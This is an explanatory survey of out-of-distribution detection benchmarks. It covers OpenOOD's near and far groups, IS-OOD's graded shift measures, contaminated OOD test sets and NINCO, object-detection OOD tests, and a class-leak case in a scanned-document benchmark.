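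Zhang and colleagues criticise the benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, which sorts individual ImageNet-21K images into difficulty groups using the scores of the detector being tested. ASH and maximum softmax would therefore get different images in their easiest groups. OpenOOD avoids this problem by using the same groups for every detector. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also criticises the benchmark by Galil and colleagues for ignoring covariate shift, and replaces its groups with graded measures of semantic and covariate shift.

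### New content in a new style

A handwritten digit differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in colour, background and texture as well as content. A detector could flag every digit by its style alone, without identifying the class as new.

Ahmed and Courville raised this concern in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), before OpenOOD existed. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper for the division into near and far. Ahmed and Courville point out that low-level image statistics are enough to tell house numbers or scenes from CIFAR-10 images, and they found that trivial baselines did reasonably well on the benchmarks of the time. They argue that a detector for object recognition should flag new objects and ignore differences in cameras or image compression.

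They recommend training on all but one class of a dataset and using the missing class as OOD data. With CIFAR-10, this means training a classifier on nine classes, testing it with the tenth as OOD data, and repeating the process for each class. All the images come from the same source, so style is much less of a clue to which ones are OOD. For a harder version, they propose groups of similar ImageNet classes, including six kinds of spider and six kinds of fungus.

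Zhang and colleagues agree that splitting one dataset keeps the style similar, but object that it leaves too few classes to represent practical use. Instead, they gave each near group at least one dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection. Zhang and colleagues also excluded some popular test sets, including the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images that Liang and colleagues used, because resizing left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

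The far sets still combine both kinds of shift, and some of the version 1.5 results suggest that this matters. The Gram method looks for unusual correlations between features in the network's intermediate layers. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 51.66% for near-OOD, barely better than guessing, but 73.36% for far-OOD. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers scores 46.31% and 66.00%. A similar detector was also strongest on corrupted images in BROAD. These detectors probably respond more to how a picture looks than to what it shows, but the far-OOD results can't confirm this because the far sets also differ in content.

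The first version of OpenOOD provides another example in DRÆM, which was designed to find defects in photographs of industrial products and does not use class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.4% for DRÆM on the far sets, higher than for any post-hoc method. On the near sets, DRÆM scored 72.7%, well below the 80.1% of maximum softmax probability. Knowing the classes seems to help much more with near data than with far data.

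*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple model of low-level feature statistics detected covariate shift almost perfectly, and concludes that leading detectors rely too heavily on this kind of shift. In OpenOOD v1.5, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K falls by more than 10 points when known classes in unfamiliar styles also count as in-distribution.

Near sets can have the same problem. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) points out that a dataset of new classes can contain hidden covariate shifts if its makers collected the images differently from ImageNet's, and that a detector can exploit these shifts. This could apply to NINCO, and to Tiny ImageNet when the ID data are CIFAR-10.

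Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing the two kinds of shift separately. They note that using Places images as OOD data for an ImageNet classifier changes class and style together. They test new classes with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard, and covariate shift with corrupted and restyled images of known ImageNet classes. Separating the shifts makes it easier to see why a detector succeeds or fails. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) points out that "semantic shift" is poorly defined, so some benchmarks are trivial and others contain OOD images that are practically impossible to detect.

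### Averages within a group

Zhang and colleagues report the average AUROC over the datasets in each group, which can hide large differences. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) gives separate results for the same six OOD datasets with CIFAR-100 as ID. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class:

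| OOD dataset | Group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Far | 79.46 |
| SVHN | Far | 77.27 |
| Textures | Far | 66.80 |
| Places365 | Far | 70.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 75.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 76.17 |

SHE's averages are 73.47% for far and 75.63% for near. Both its easiest and its hardest datasets are in the far group. The far average alone doesn't show that SHE is much worse at detecting textures than digits.

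The average also depends on which datasets are in the group. Two of the four far sets contain digits, so digits make up half of the far result. There's no obvious reason to think that half of the unfamiliar images a deployed classifier receives will be digits. With only the digit sets, the far average would be 78.4%, and near-OOD would look harder. With only Textures and Places365, it would be 68.6%, and far-OOD would look harder by 7 points.

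The near group for ImageNet-1K weights SSB-hard and NINCO equally, even though SSB-hard is more than eight times as large, so each NINCO image affects the result about eight times as much as each SSB-hard image. Pooling the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight, which is no less arbitrary. Equal weights at least keep the larger dataset from dominating the result, but neither weighting is based on how often a deployed system would encounter such images.

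Averaging across benchmarks also mixes different meanings of "near". *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average near-OOD AUROC of 83.88% for maximum softmax probability over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. The near sets for the two CIFAR benchmarks are similar in content to the ID data, while those for ImageNet-200 are the ones that detectors found hard, so it's unclear what the average is supposed to measure.

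### Why keep the two groups?

The best argument for reporting near and far test sets separately is that a single average could hide failures on the near ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, most datasets in earlier OOD research would count as far. A detector could therefore get excellent results on them while failing on unfamiliar objects that look like the training images.

A benchmark that includes hard datasets can still hide such failures if it averages scores across all its datasets. Over all five ImageNet-1K test sets, the average AUROC would be 82.5% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 81.5% for maximum softmax probability. The nearest-neighbour distance would appear slightly better, although it's 5 points worse on the near sets. Separate scores for near and far sets are useful even if the groups are based on difficulty, because a tester can learn how a detector does on hard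 data without knowing why the data are hard.

Separate results can also show whether an improvement is mainly in near-OOD or far-OOD detection. AugMix, a training method that mixes altered versions of each image, raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16%, but its far-OOD AUROC only from 95.74% to 96.05%. By contrast, CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, is substantially better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at far-OOD detection without further training, but the comparison on near-OOD is inconclusive.

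A shared protocol also makes papers comparable, even if the labels are imperfect. The individual near-OOD results for maximum softmax in *RankOOD*, published two years after version 1.5 first appeared, are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, including the variation between training runs. The numbers were probably copied rather than measured again. A standard test makes this possible, so researchers can compare a new detector with dozens of old ones without running them all, provided that they use the same datasets, classifier and tuning rules.

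Zhang and colleagues publish the results for each dataset online, so researchers don't have to rely on the group averages. They can check whether a detector fails on a particular dataset, and can regroup the datasets by content, style or difficulty.

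## IS-OOD: measuring degrees of shift instead of two groups

Splitting OOD data into near and far gives only two groups, and even the line between ID and OOD is often unclear. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xingming Long and three colleagues compare the problem to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does, and nobody can say which grain made the difference. The researchers argue that nobody can say exactly how different an image must be from the training data to count as OOD, either.

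Class labels don't reliably show whether an image is OOD. A benchmark may count an "African bush elephant" as OOD for a classifier trained on the class "African elephant". A picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is also one of the classifier's classes. Other researchers have removed such images by hand, but this is slow and depends on personal judgement. Long and colleagues propose measuring degrees of shift instead of sorting images into two groups. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), measures how far each image has shifted from ImageNet-1K, with separate degrees for semantic and covariate shift.

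### Splitting CLIP's features

The measurements come from CLIP, which turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, its feature. A picture's feature should resemble that of its caption. The distance between two features mixes content with style, so Long and colleagues first separate the two:

1. They combine ImageNet-21K labels with descriptions of style or image quality to make short texts. Each training step uses three texts, for example "a sketch of a dog", "a blurry photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a cup".
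2. They multiply each text's feature by a square matrix W, and call the first half of the result semantic and the second half covariate.
3. They adjust W until the two dogs are closer together in the semantic half than the two sketches are, by at least a fixed margin. In the covariate half, the two sketches must be closer.
4. They apply the same W to the features of images.

For the semantic half, the quantity to minimise is

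L = d(standard, new style) − d(standard, new class) + α

where d is the cosine distance and α is the margin. The covariate half uses the same formula with the two distances swapped. A further penalty keeps W close to orthogonal, which means that it rotates the features without stretching them and so loses no information. The training uses text because it is easy to change one word and leave the rest alone, whereas few large image collections have labels for style.

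An image's semantic shift is the distance between its semantic half and that of the tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image, since the closest image could be a fluke. Covariate shift is measured the same way, using the other half. Long and colleagues divide each scale into eight levels and sort 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 64 bins.

The images are spread very unevenly across the bins. The fullest bin has 840,241 images, while the one with the smallest semantic shift and largest covariate shift has none. Images with new content in ImageNet-21K tend to look different too, so it is hard to study semantic shift separately from covariate shift. The dataset also has few unusual styles.

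Long and colleagues therefore made a second dataset, Syn-IS, with an image generator. They paired ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as watercolour, pixel art and papercut, and generated 5,000 images for each of the 64 bins. They assigned the bins by comparing the text of each prompt with the ImageNet-1K images, so an image can end up in the wrong bin if the generator ignores part of its prompt.

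### How detectors respond

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, using one bin at a time as the OOD data. They averaged the AUROCs at each level of one scale and fitted a straight line through the eight averages. The table gives the slope of that line, in AUROC points per level. A positive slope means detection gets easier as the shift grows.

| Detector | ImageNet-21K: semantic | ImageNet-21K: covariate | Syn-IS: semantic | Syn-IS: covariate |
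|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Maximum softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

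On ImageNet-21K, semantic shift matters most for nearly all the detection methods. Maximum softmax probability gains about 39 points over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, gains only about 9. RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features before computing a score, gains even less. Long and colleagues suggest that these two methods may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract.

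The Syn-IS results complicate this explanation for GradNorm. Its semantic slope there is steeper than that of maximum softmax probability, ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance, so its weak response to new content isn't a fixed property of the method. GradNorm tends to flag images for which the classifier spreads its probability evenly. Long and colleagues attribute its drop in AUROC on Syn-IS to this tendency, because many ImageNet-21K photographs show several objects, while each Syn-IS prompt names one. Clutter might also explain the flat slope on ImageNet-21K, if it raises the score whether or not the main object is new. RankFeat's semantic slope is nearly flat on both datasets.

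Covariate shift makes detection harder for seven of the eight detectors on ImageNet-21K, but easier for five of them on Syn-IS. Long and colleagues think a mild change of style only obscures the content, whereas a papercut or a constructivist poster looks so odd that the detector flags the style itself. On Syn-IS, the Mahalanobis distance responds even more to style than to content. Long and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but all the bins serve as OOD data, so the slopes don't show how often a detector would reject a known class in the same style. Syn-IS also compares generated images with real photographs, and Long and colleagues suspect that some detectors pick up traces of the generator.

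Measuring performance at different degrees of shift can show differences between detectors that a single score hides. On all of ImageNet-21K, GradNorm has an AUROC of 70.1% and maximum softmax probability has 68.0%. When Long and colleagues kept only images with larger semantic shifts, GradNorm reached 73.0% and maximum softmax probability reached 79.5%. The better detector thus depends on how large a shift the benchmark requires, which is a good reason to report results across the whole range of shifts.

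The slope is less useful as a measure of quality. Long and colleagues prefer detectors with a steep semantic slope and a flat covariate one, but a detector that caught every image at every level would have a semantic slope of zero. A steep slope partly reflects failure at the lowest levels. That may be acceptable if those images shouldn't count as OOD anyway, but then we still have to decide how much shift makes an image OOD.

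AUPR isn't useful on the ImageNet-21K bins either, because prevalence varies so much between them. Long and colleagues found that smaller bins generally got higher AUPRs, and they advise against using these values to compare detectors. Syn-IS avoids this problem because its bins are the same size.

### CLIP as the ruler

Long and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's text and image features aren't perfectly aligned, so a matrix fitted to text may not split image features as cleanly. To check, they classified ImageNet-1K test images using each half of the image features. The semantic half classified 67.49% of the images correctly, close to the 70.11% for the complete features. It did slightly better than the complete features on restyled images of ImageNet classes, which suggests that W had removed some of the style.

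The covariate half identified the correct class 7.31% of the time. The paper calls this extremely low, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so some information about content has leaked into the half that is meant to measure style. The check also uses only class names, so it doesn't show how well the covariate half measures style. The evidence for that is mostly example images.

Even a perfect split would leave a bigger problem, because the shifts are measured with CLIP, which is itself a learned model. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" and assume that it was trained on enough data to assess every image in the benchmark fairly. But if CLIP can't distinguish two kinds of fungus, a new fungus will get a semantic shift near zero, even if a mycologist could easily tell them apart.

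The measure of shift may also favour detectors that use a similar method. The nearest-neighbour distance has the steepest semantic slope on ImageNet-21K, and the bins are also based on a nearest-neighbour distance, although it is computed from a different network's features. A detector that used the nearest-neighbour distance on CLIP features would nearly be tested against its own scores. Sorting the images again with a different vision-language model would show how much the results depend on CLIP, and Long and colleagues recommend trying newer models.

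### Labelling one class at a time

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still divided data into ID and OOD, but they did so class by class. Their classifier recognises the 365 kinds of scene in Places365, and they wanted a test similar to tagging pictures from social media. When they gave it ImageNet photographs, it labelled an alp "mountain" and a mountain tent "campsite". Both labels are reasonable, but a benchmark that treats all of ImageNet as OOD would count a detector as wrong for accepting either photograph.

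Recalcati and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which ImageNet classes are close enough to a scene to count as ID. The automatic method uses WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and averages three measures of how close two meanings are. Depending on the cut-off, it counted 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 classes as ID. When they went through the classes by hand, they counted 356. Much of this gap probably comes from objects that belong in a scene, such as a bed in a bedroom, because WordNet's similarity measures don't capture that relationship well.

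The hand-labelled test also includes SUN397, another scene dataset, whose classes are scored from 0 (the same label as in Places365) to 3 (unrelated). One version of the test counts classes scored 0 or 1 as ID, and the other also counts those scored 2. The table gives AUROC in percent for three detectors. OODL fits a boundary around familiar features from an intermediate layer, while maximum logit uses the largest logit without applying the softmax.

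| Test | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers as OOD | 94.79 | 99.02 | 99.81 |
| All ImageNet classes as OOD, except shared ones | 64.40 | 69.79 | 71.30 |
| WordNet labels, 56 classes ID | 63.99 | 68.91 | 70.93 |
| WordNet labels, 140 classes ID | 62.28 | 66.29 | 69.54 |
| Hand labels, scores 0–1 ID | 69.56 | 75.87 | 67.49 |
| Hand labels, scores 0–2 ID | 69.83 | 76.38 | 68.43 |

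Moving the WordNet cut-off changes little, but switching from WordNet labels to hand labels changes the best method from OODL to maximum logit. The labels may not fully explain this change, since the hand-labelled test also includes images from another source. Recalcati and colleagues warn that their own labels may also reward the classifier for its mistakes. The classifier tends to label images of dogs as a veterinarian's office, whatever the background. If the annotators have marked an animal class as ID, a confident mistake of this kind counts as a correct acceptance.

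They also admit that two images of the same class can need different labels. One photograph of a bed might show a bedroom, and another only a headboard against a white background. IS-OOD can treat them differently because it measures each image separately. But anyone can read the list of ImageNet classes and dispute a particular decision, which is much harder with a distance in CLIP's feature space.

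### What the classifier can tell apart

Both remedies assume that an image has a fixed distance from the training data. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, the paper behind IS-OOD, argues that what a detector can detect also depends on what its classifier learned to distinguish.

In the simplest version, each known class is a Gaussian cloud with a centre, μ₁ to μₖ. The semantic difference space contains every direction that can be built from differences between centres, such as μ₁ − μ₂, so it has at most k − 1 dimensions. For a linear classifier, and under some simplifying assumptions, training provably shrinks the weights for all other directions to zero. If a new class differs from a known one only in those other directions, the classifier gives both the same outputs, so no score based on the outputs can separate them.

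An experiment with four-dimensional data illustrates this. The four known classes have centres at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two coordinates distinguish them. A new class at (2, 2, −2, −2) is far from all four, but maximum softmax probability can't separate it from the known class at (2, 2, 2, 2), with an AUROC of 50.5%. For a closer new class at (0, 2, 2, 2), AUROC rises to 78.4%.

The same thing happens with photographs of dogs. Long and colleagues trained one classifier on 100 breeds as separate classes, and another with those breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. They used 26 unseen breeds as OOD data. The energy score had an AUROC of 76.2% with the first classifier and 52.2% with the second. The IS-OOD bins would be the same in both cases, because CLIP doesn't depend on how the training labels are grouped.

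The theory relies on assumptions that real networks don't satisfy exactly, so they also offer a practical check, the OOD separability probe. They freeze a trained classifier's features and fit a simple linear model to tell ID images from OOD ones, using half of the OOD dataset and an equal number of ID images. The probe's AUROC shows whether the features contain the information needed to separate the two sets. These are results for ResNet-50, in percent:

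| OOD data | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 98.7 | 86.2 |
| SSB-hard | 96.8 | 77.2 |
| NINCO | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5 | 58.9 |

ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. Even a probe trained to separate it from the original test set can barely do so, so a poor score there is little evidence of a detector's quality. On iNaturalist, both the probe and the best detector score close to 100%, which leaves little room to compare good detectors. SSB-hard looks more useful because the features contain the information needed to separate it from the original test set, but the detectors don't use it.

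A high probe score isn't enough to call a test trivial, though. The probe scores almost as high on SSB-hard as on OpenImage-O, where it gets 97.1% and the best detector gets 93.8%. The probe's score is also a somewhat unfair target for detectors, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the OOD data it will face, and a detector normally has none. The score also doesn't show what separates the sets. ImageNet-C contains only known classes, so the probe's 98.7% there must come from the corruptions. The probe is therefore better for identifying impossible tests than for confirming that a possible one measures the right thing.

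### When the system has to find the object first

An image classifier outputs an answer for every image. An object detector, such as the one in a driver-assistance system, also has to locate the objects. It draws boxes around possible objects, labels them, and discards the boxes below a confidence threshold. OOD scores apply only to the remaining boxes, so they can't flag an unfamiliar animal if the detector never draws a box around it.

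*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard benchmark for this task misses such failures because it calculates AUROC only from the remaining boxes. When Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, was trained on driving scenes, 59% of the images in one OOD set had no boxes.

Images that contained known classes were removed, new images were added, and the images were divided into three groups. For object detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, the near group has objects similar to a known class, such as zebras, which resemble horses, and laptops, which resemble televisions. The far group has the rest. The "farther" group is for object detectors trained on BDD100k, a set of driving scenes. Similarities computed with CLIP supported the division into three groups.

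The table gives percentages for Faster R-CNN on the images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. ViM is an OOD score that combines features and logits. An object counts as found if a box overlaps it well enough and the score flags the box as unknown.

| | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: AUROC | 86.5 | 82.3 | 72.4 |
| Energy: unknown objects found | 24.8 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
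| Energy: unknown objects taken for a known class | 16.0 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| ViM: AUROC | 75.7 | 77.8 | 91.4 |
| ViM: unknown objects found | 6.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| ViM: unknown objects taken for a known class | 38.3 | 17.9 | 1.1 |

ViM has its highest AUROC on the farther group, but the detector put boxes around only about 5% of the objects there (3.9% found plus 1.1% mistaken for a known class). In the near group, it put boxes around about 45%. Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to find but also easier to mistake for a known class, and suggest that localisation is the reason. An object detector learns to put boxes around known classes and treat everything else as background, so it is more likely to box an unknown object that resembles a known one, as a zebra resembles a horse.

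The second half of their conclusion needs some care, because an object without a box can't be mistaken for anything. Among the objects that did get a box, energy missed 39% in the near group, 50% in the far group and 40% in the farther group, which shows little trend. ViM missed 86%, 87% and 22%, so for that score the objects in the farther group were less confusing.

The comparison between near and far is also cleaner than the one with the farther group, which involves different training data. RT-DETR, a transformer-based object detector, doesn't follow the pattern in the farther group. With the Mahalanobis distance, it found 22.8% of the near objects and 6.6% of the far ones, but 25.0% of the farther ones. All these shares depend on the confidence threshold, since a lower one would leave more boxes to score. They also depend on how complete the labels are, because flagging an unknown object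 that nobody has labelled counts as an error.

These results limit the use of "near" and "far" as general measures of difficulty. An object that resembles a known class is usually harder to recognise as new, but an object detector has to detect the object first, and the resemblance helps it do that. The same zebra can therefore be hard for an image classifier and relatively easy for an object detector.

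## ImageNet and Tobacco documents: known classes inside the test for unknown ones

A test of OOD detection depends on correct labels, but some images labelled OOD show classes that the classifier knows. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked twelve OOD sets that researchers have used with ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from the 1,000 classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed none, even in the background. They ignored images they were unsure about, which made up at most 6.7% of a set.

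The last two columns of the table are calculations for an ideal detector that ranks every truly OOD image above every ID image and scores known objects in the OOD set the same way it scores ImageNet test images. All figures are percentages.

| OOD set | Images showing a known class | FPR95, ideal detector | AUROC, ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (50 scene categories) | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
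| Species (wildlife) | 57.0 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
| Benchmark by Galil and colleagues | 38.2 | 36.3 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 30.5 | 84.0 |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9 | 25.6 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0 | 19.0 | 90.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
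| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |

In 1,000 Places images, about 595 would show a known class. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the ideal detector would accept 565 of these contaminated images, so its FPR95 would be 56.5% even though it never accepts a truly OOD image. If the contaminated share is p, its AUROC would be 1 − p/2, because a truly OOD image always outranks an ID image but a contaminated image outranks one only half the time.

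A worse detector can get a better FPR95. Suppose it recognises only half of the known objects in Places and also wrongly accepts 10% of the truly OOD images. It would accept about 298 contaminated images and 41 truly OOD ones, for an FPR95 of 34%.

### Where the known classes come from

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has a category called "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Comparing names would catch some of these cases, but five of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, whose classes can be broader or narrower than those in ImageNet-1K, as "rainbow lorikeet" is narrower than "lorikeet". WordNet, the source of the class names, doesn't list "police dog" under any breed, but most of the photographs in that class show German shepherds.

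Other images have a label that doesn't overlap with any known class but happen to show an object from one. For example, an image of a table knife also shows a plate, and an image labeled "striped" shows a zebra. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these incidental contaminations, as opposed to categorical ones such as the hayfield.

Incidental contamination, where an out-of-distribution image also contains an object from a known class, penalises a classifier for recognising that object. One photograph shows a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, near some oranges, which are. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, so the benchmark counted the image as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 was credited with a success because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

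Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by testing a vision transformer on the samples before and after removing contaminated images. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The drop should roughly equal the contaminated share times the difference between the acceptance rates for contaminated and clean images. On Species, the Mahalanobis distance must therefore have accepted contaminated images about 58 points more often than clean ones, and softmax about 45 points more often. Because the Mahalanobis distance was better at telling known content from unknown, contamination raised its FPR95 more.

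A detector can beat the ideal detector's AUROC by flagging images of known objects as unknown. This probably happens on Textures, where the best of ten detectors in Long and colleagues' study reached 97.5%. On SSB-hard, the best of the ten reached 77.2%, far below the study's separability probe but close to the 79.2% that an ideal detector would get if Long and colleagues' copy of SSB-hard is contaminated at the same rate. The probe can score higher because it learns to recognise the dataset, including pictures of lorikeets that a detector should accept.

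SSB-hard also makes up half of the near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. At the same contamination rate, an ideal detector would average 89.6% on the near-OOD datasets, so part of their difficulty may come from the labels.

### How the authors built NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that making a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires inspecting the images by hand. An automatic filter would need the detector that the set is supposed to test. They therefore built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), the other near set in OpenOOD v1.5, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 classes from Species, seven from a food dataset, four from a general object dataset, four from photographs of nursing homes, three from Places and one from ImageNet-21K. They collected the other ten from websites.

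They first checked whether each candidate class as a whole could count as OOD. An ImageNet class has several keywords in WordNet, and a training photograph may fit only one of them, so they rejected any candidate that fell under any keyword of any class. For example, one ImageNet class has the keywords "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, but they rejected the Sumatran orangutan because it is also an orangutan. They counted the northern elephant seal as OOD because, unlike a sea lion, it has no visible ears.

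They then looked at every image in the chosen classes. Since nobody can remember 1,000 class names, their screen showed the five ImageNet classes that a vision transformer ranked as most likely. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide. They also removed images that didn't show the new object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

The on-screen reminder may have slightly biased the test in favour of detectors based on networks similar to the transformer. A person is more likely to notice a known object that the transformer has named, so any known objects that remain are more likely to be ones that transformers overlook. The effect is probably small, because the authors inspected every image themselves.

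The choice of classes matters more. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied and difficult ones, and acknowledge that there is no way to draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter. An average over NINCO therefore doesn't estimate the error rate in use. It also hides large differences between classes. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0% on California pitcher plants, 84% on donuts (which the classifier mistakes for bagels) and 98% on Galápagos fur seals (which it mistakes for sea lions). The seals can be recognised, since a transformer trained to name the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of them as fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class. The differences between classes also matter when a tester resamples the set.

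### Changes in the rankings

With this transformer, ViM ranks first of eleven methods on the older, contaminated sets but third on NINCO, with a mean FPR95 of 32.6%. The Mahalanobis distance is best on NINCO, with 27.5%. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, rises from sixth to second, with 31.2%.

The ranking of classifiers changed too. With maximum softmax probability as the score, transformers pretrained with CLIP were the strongest on the older sets. On NINCO, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was slightly better, at 47.2% to the best CLIP model's 48.8% (lower is better).

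These changes can't all be attributed to contamination, because NINCO also contains different classes. A fairer comparison uses the same sets before and after cleaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their detectors on cleaned samples of eleven older sets and found that the results varied between sets but largely supported the same conclusions as NINCO. The new ranking of methods doesn't hold for every classifier. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 85.9% on NINCO, worse than the 72.4% of maximum softmax probability.

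A detector that does well on NINCO can still fail on easy cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", each with 400 artificial images such as plain colours, stripes or noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, roughly what a covered or broken camera would produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failed tests separately from the NINCO average, where a complete failure on black images would hardly show.

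### Tobacco documents: an AUROC of 0.326

The OOD images in NINCO are clean, but the data used to fit the detector can still contaminate a test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in Tobacco, a benchmark of scanned documents. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its results need independent confirmation.

The classifier was LayoutLMv3, a document transformer, trained to sort documents into types such as memo, form and résumé. Balachandran was auditing a detector that switches off random groups of the network's attention heads 25 times and records the changes in its internal representation of the document as a "signature" of 77 numbers. The detector fits one Gaussian to the signatures of the ID training documents, and a document's OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance from its signature to the Gaussian's centre.

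This detector had an AUROC of 0.326 with memos as the OOD class. On the network's ordinary features, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.634. But a linear classifier given the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly in all five training runs.

This happened because the network had learned "memo" as one of its classes, and the training memos were among the documents used to fit the Gaussian. Someone who wants a hard near-OOD test could easily make this mistake by picking a training class that resembles the others and relabelling it "OOD".

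This explains why the detector failed, but not fully why it scored so far below 0.5. If memos were only as familiar as any other class, AUROC should be about 0.5. For it to be 0.326, memos must also lie closer to the centre of the Gaussian than most of the other test documents. Balachandran describes the trained class as squarely inside the bulk of the ID data. A single Gaussian has only one centre, so some classes will be nearer to it than others.

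If the score is fixed and the classes are the same size, some classes must have an AUROC of 0.5 or lower. When each class in turn is treated as OOD and compared with the rest, every pair of classes appears twice, once in each direction, and the pair's two AUROCs add up to 1. The average over all the classes is therefore exactly 0.5. Balachandran later leaked five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on purpose, one at a time. With a ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC ranged from 0.251 for cars to 0.729 for cats, with an average of 0.48. A leak can therefore produce an AUROC far below 0.5, or one that just looks like the result of a difficult test.

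To correct the Tobacco test, Balachandran deleted all the memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detector. AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The same procedure, called leave-class-out, gave 0.888 for résumés, 0.891 for forms and 0.818 for scientific documents. This took 20 retrained networks, five for each class, and a similar experiment on newsgroup posts took another 15. The new detector wasn't much use in the corrected test, because the plain Mahalanobis distance on the network's features reached 0.937 on memos.

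### A test for the leak

Retraining is expensive, so Balachandran proposes a cheaper check that uses features already computed. It raises an alarm if both of these are true:

- a linear classifier trained with ID and OOD labels separates the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances has an AUROC below 0.65

A network learns to separate the classes it is trained on, so a leaked class should be almost perfectly separable with labels, even though a detector fitted on that class scores it as in-distribution. A class that is new and hard to detect should be hard to separate even with labels.

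Balachandran tested the two cut-offs from the Tobacco case on 52 settings, using two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 20 settings, the "OOD" class was in the data used to fit the detector. Another 20 used the same networks and classes but left the class out of the fit. The other 12 used images from different datasets. The check flagged 18 of the 20 leaks (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 31 of the 32 clean settings (specificity). The 95% intervals are 70–97% for sensitivity and 84–99% for specificity, but the real uncertainty is larger because all 52 settings share four trained networks.

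Both missed leaks were of cats, which lie far enough from the other classes to score above 0.65 even when the detector has been fitted on them. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, where the linear classifier scored 0.953 and the better distance scored 0.635.

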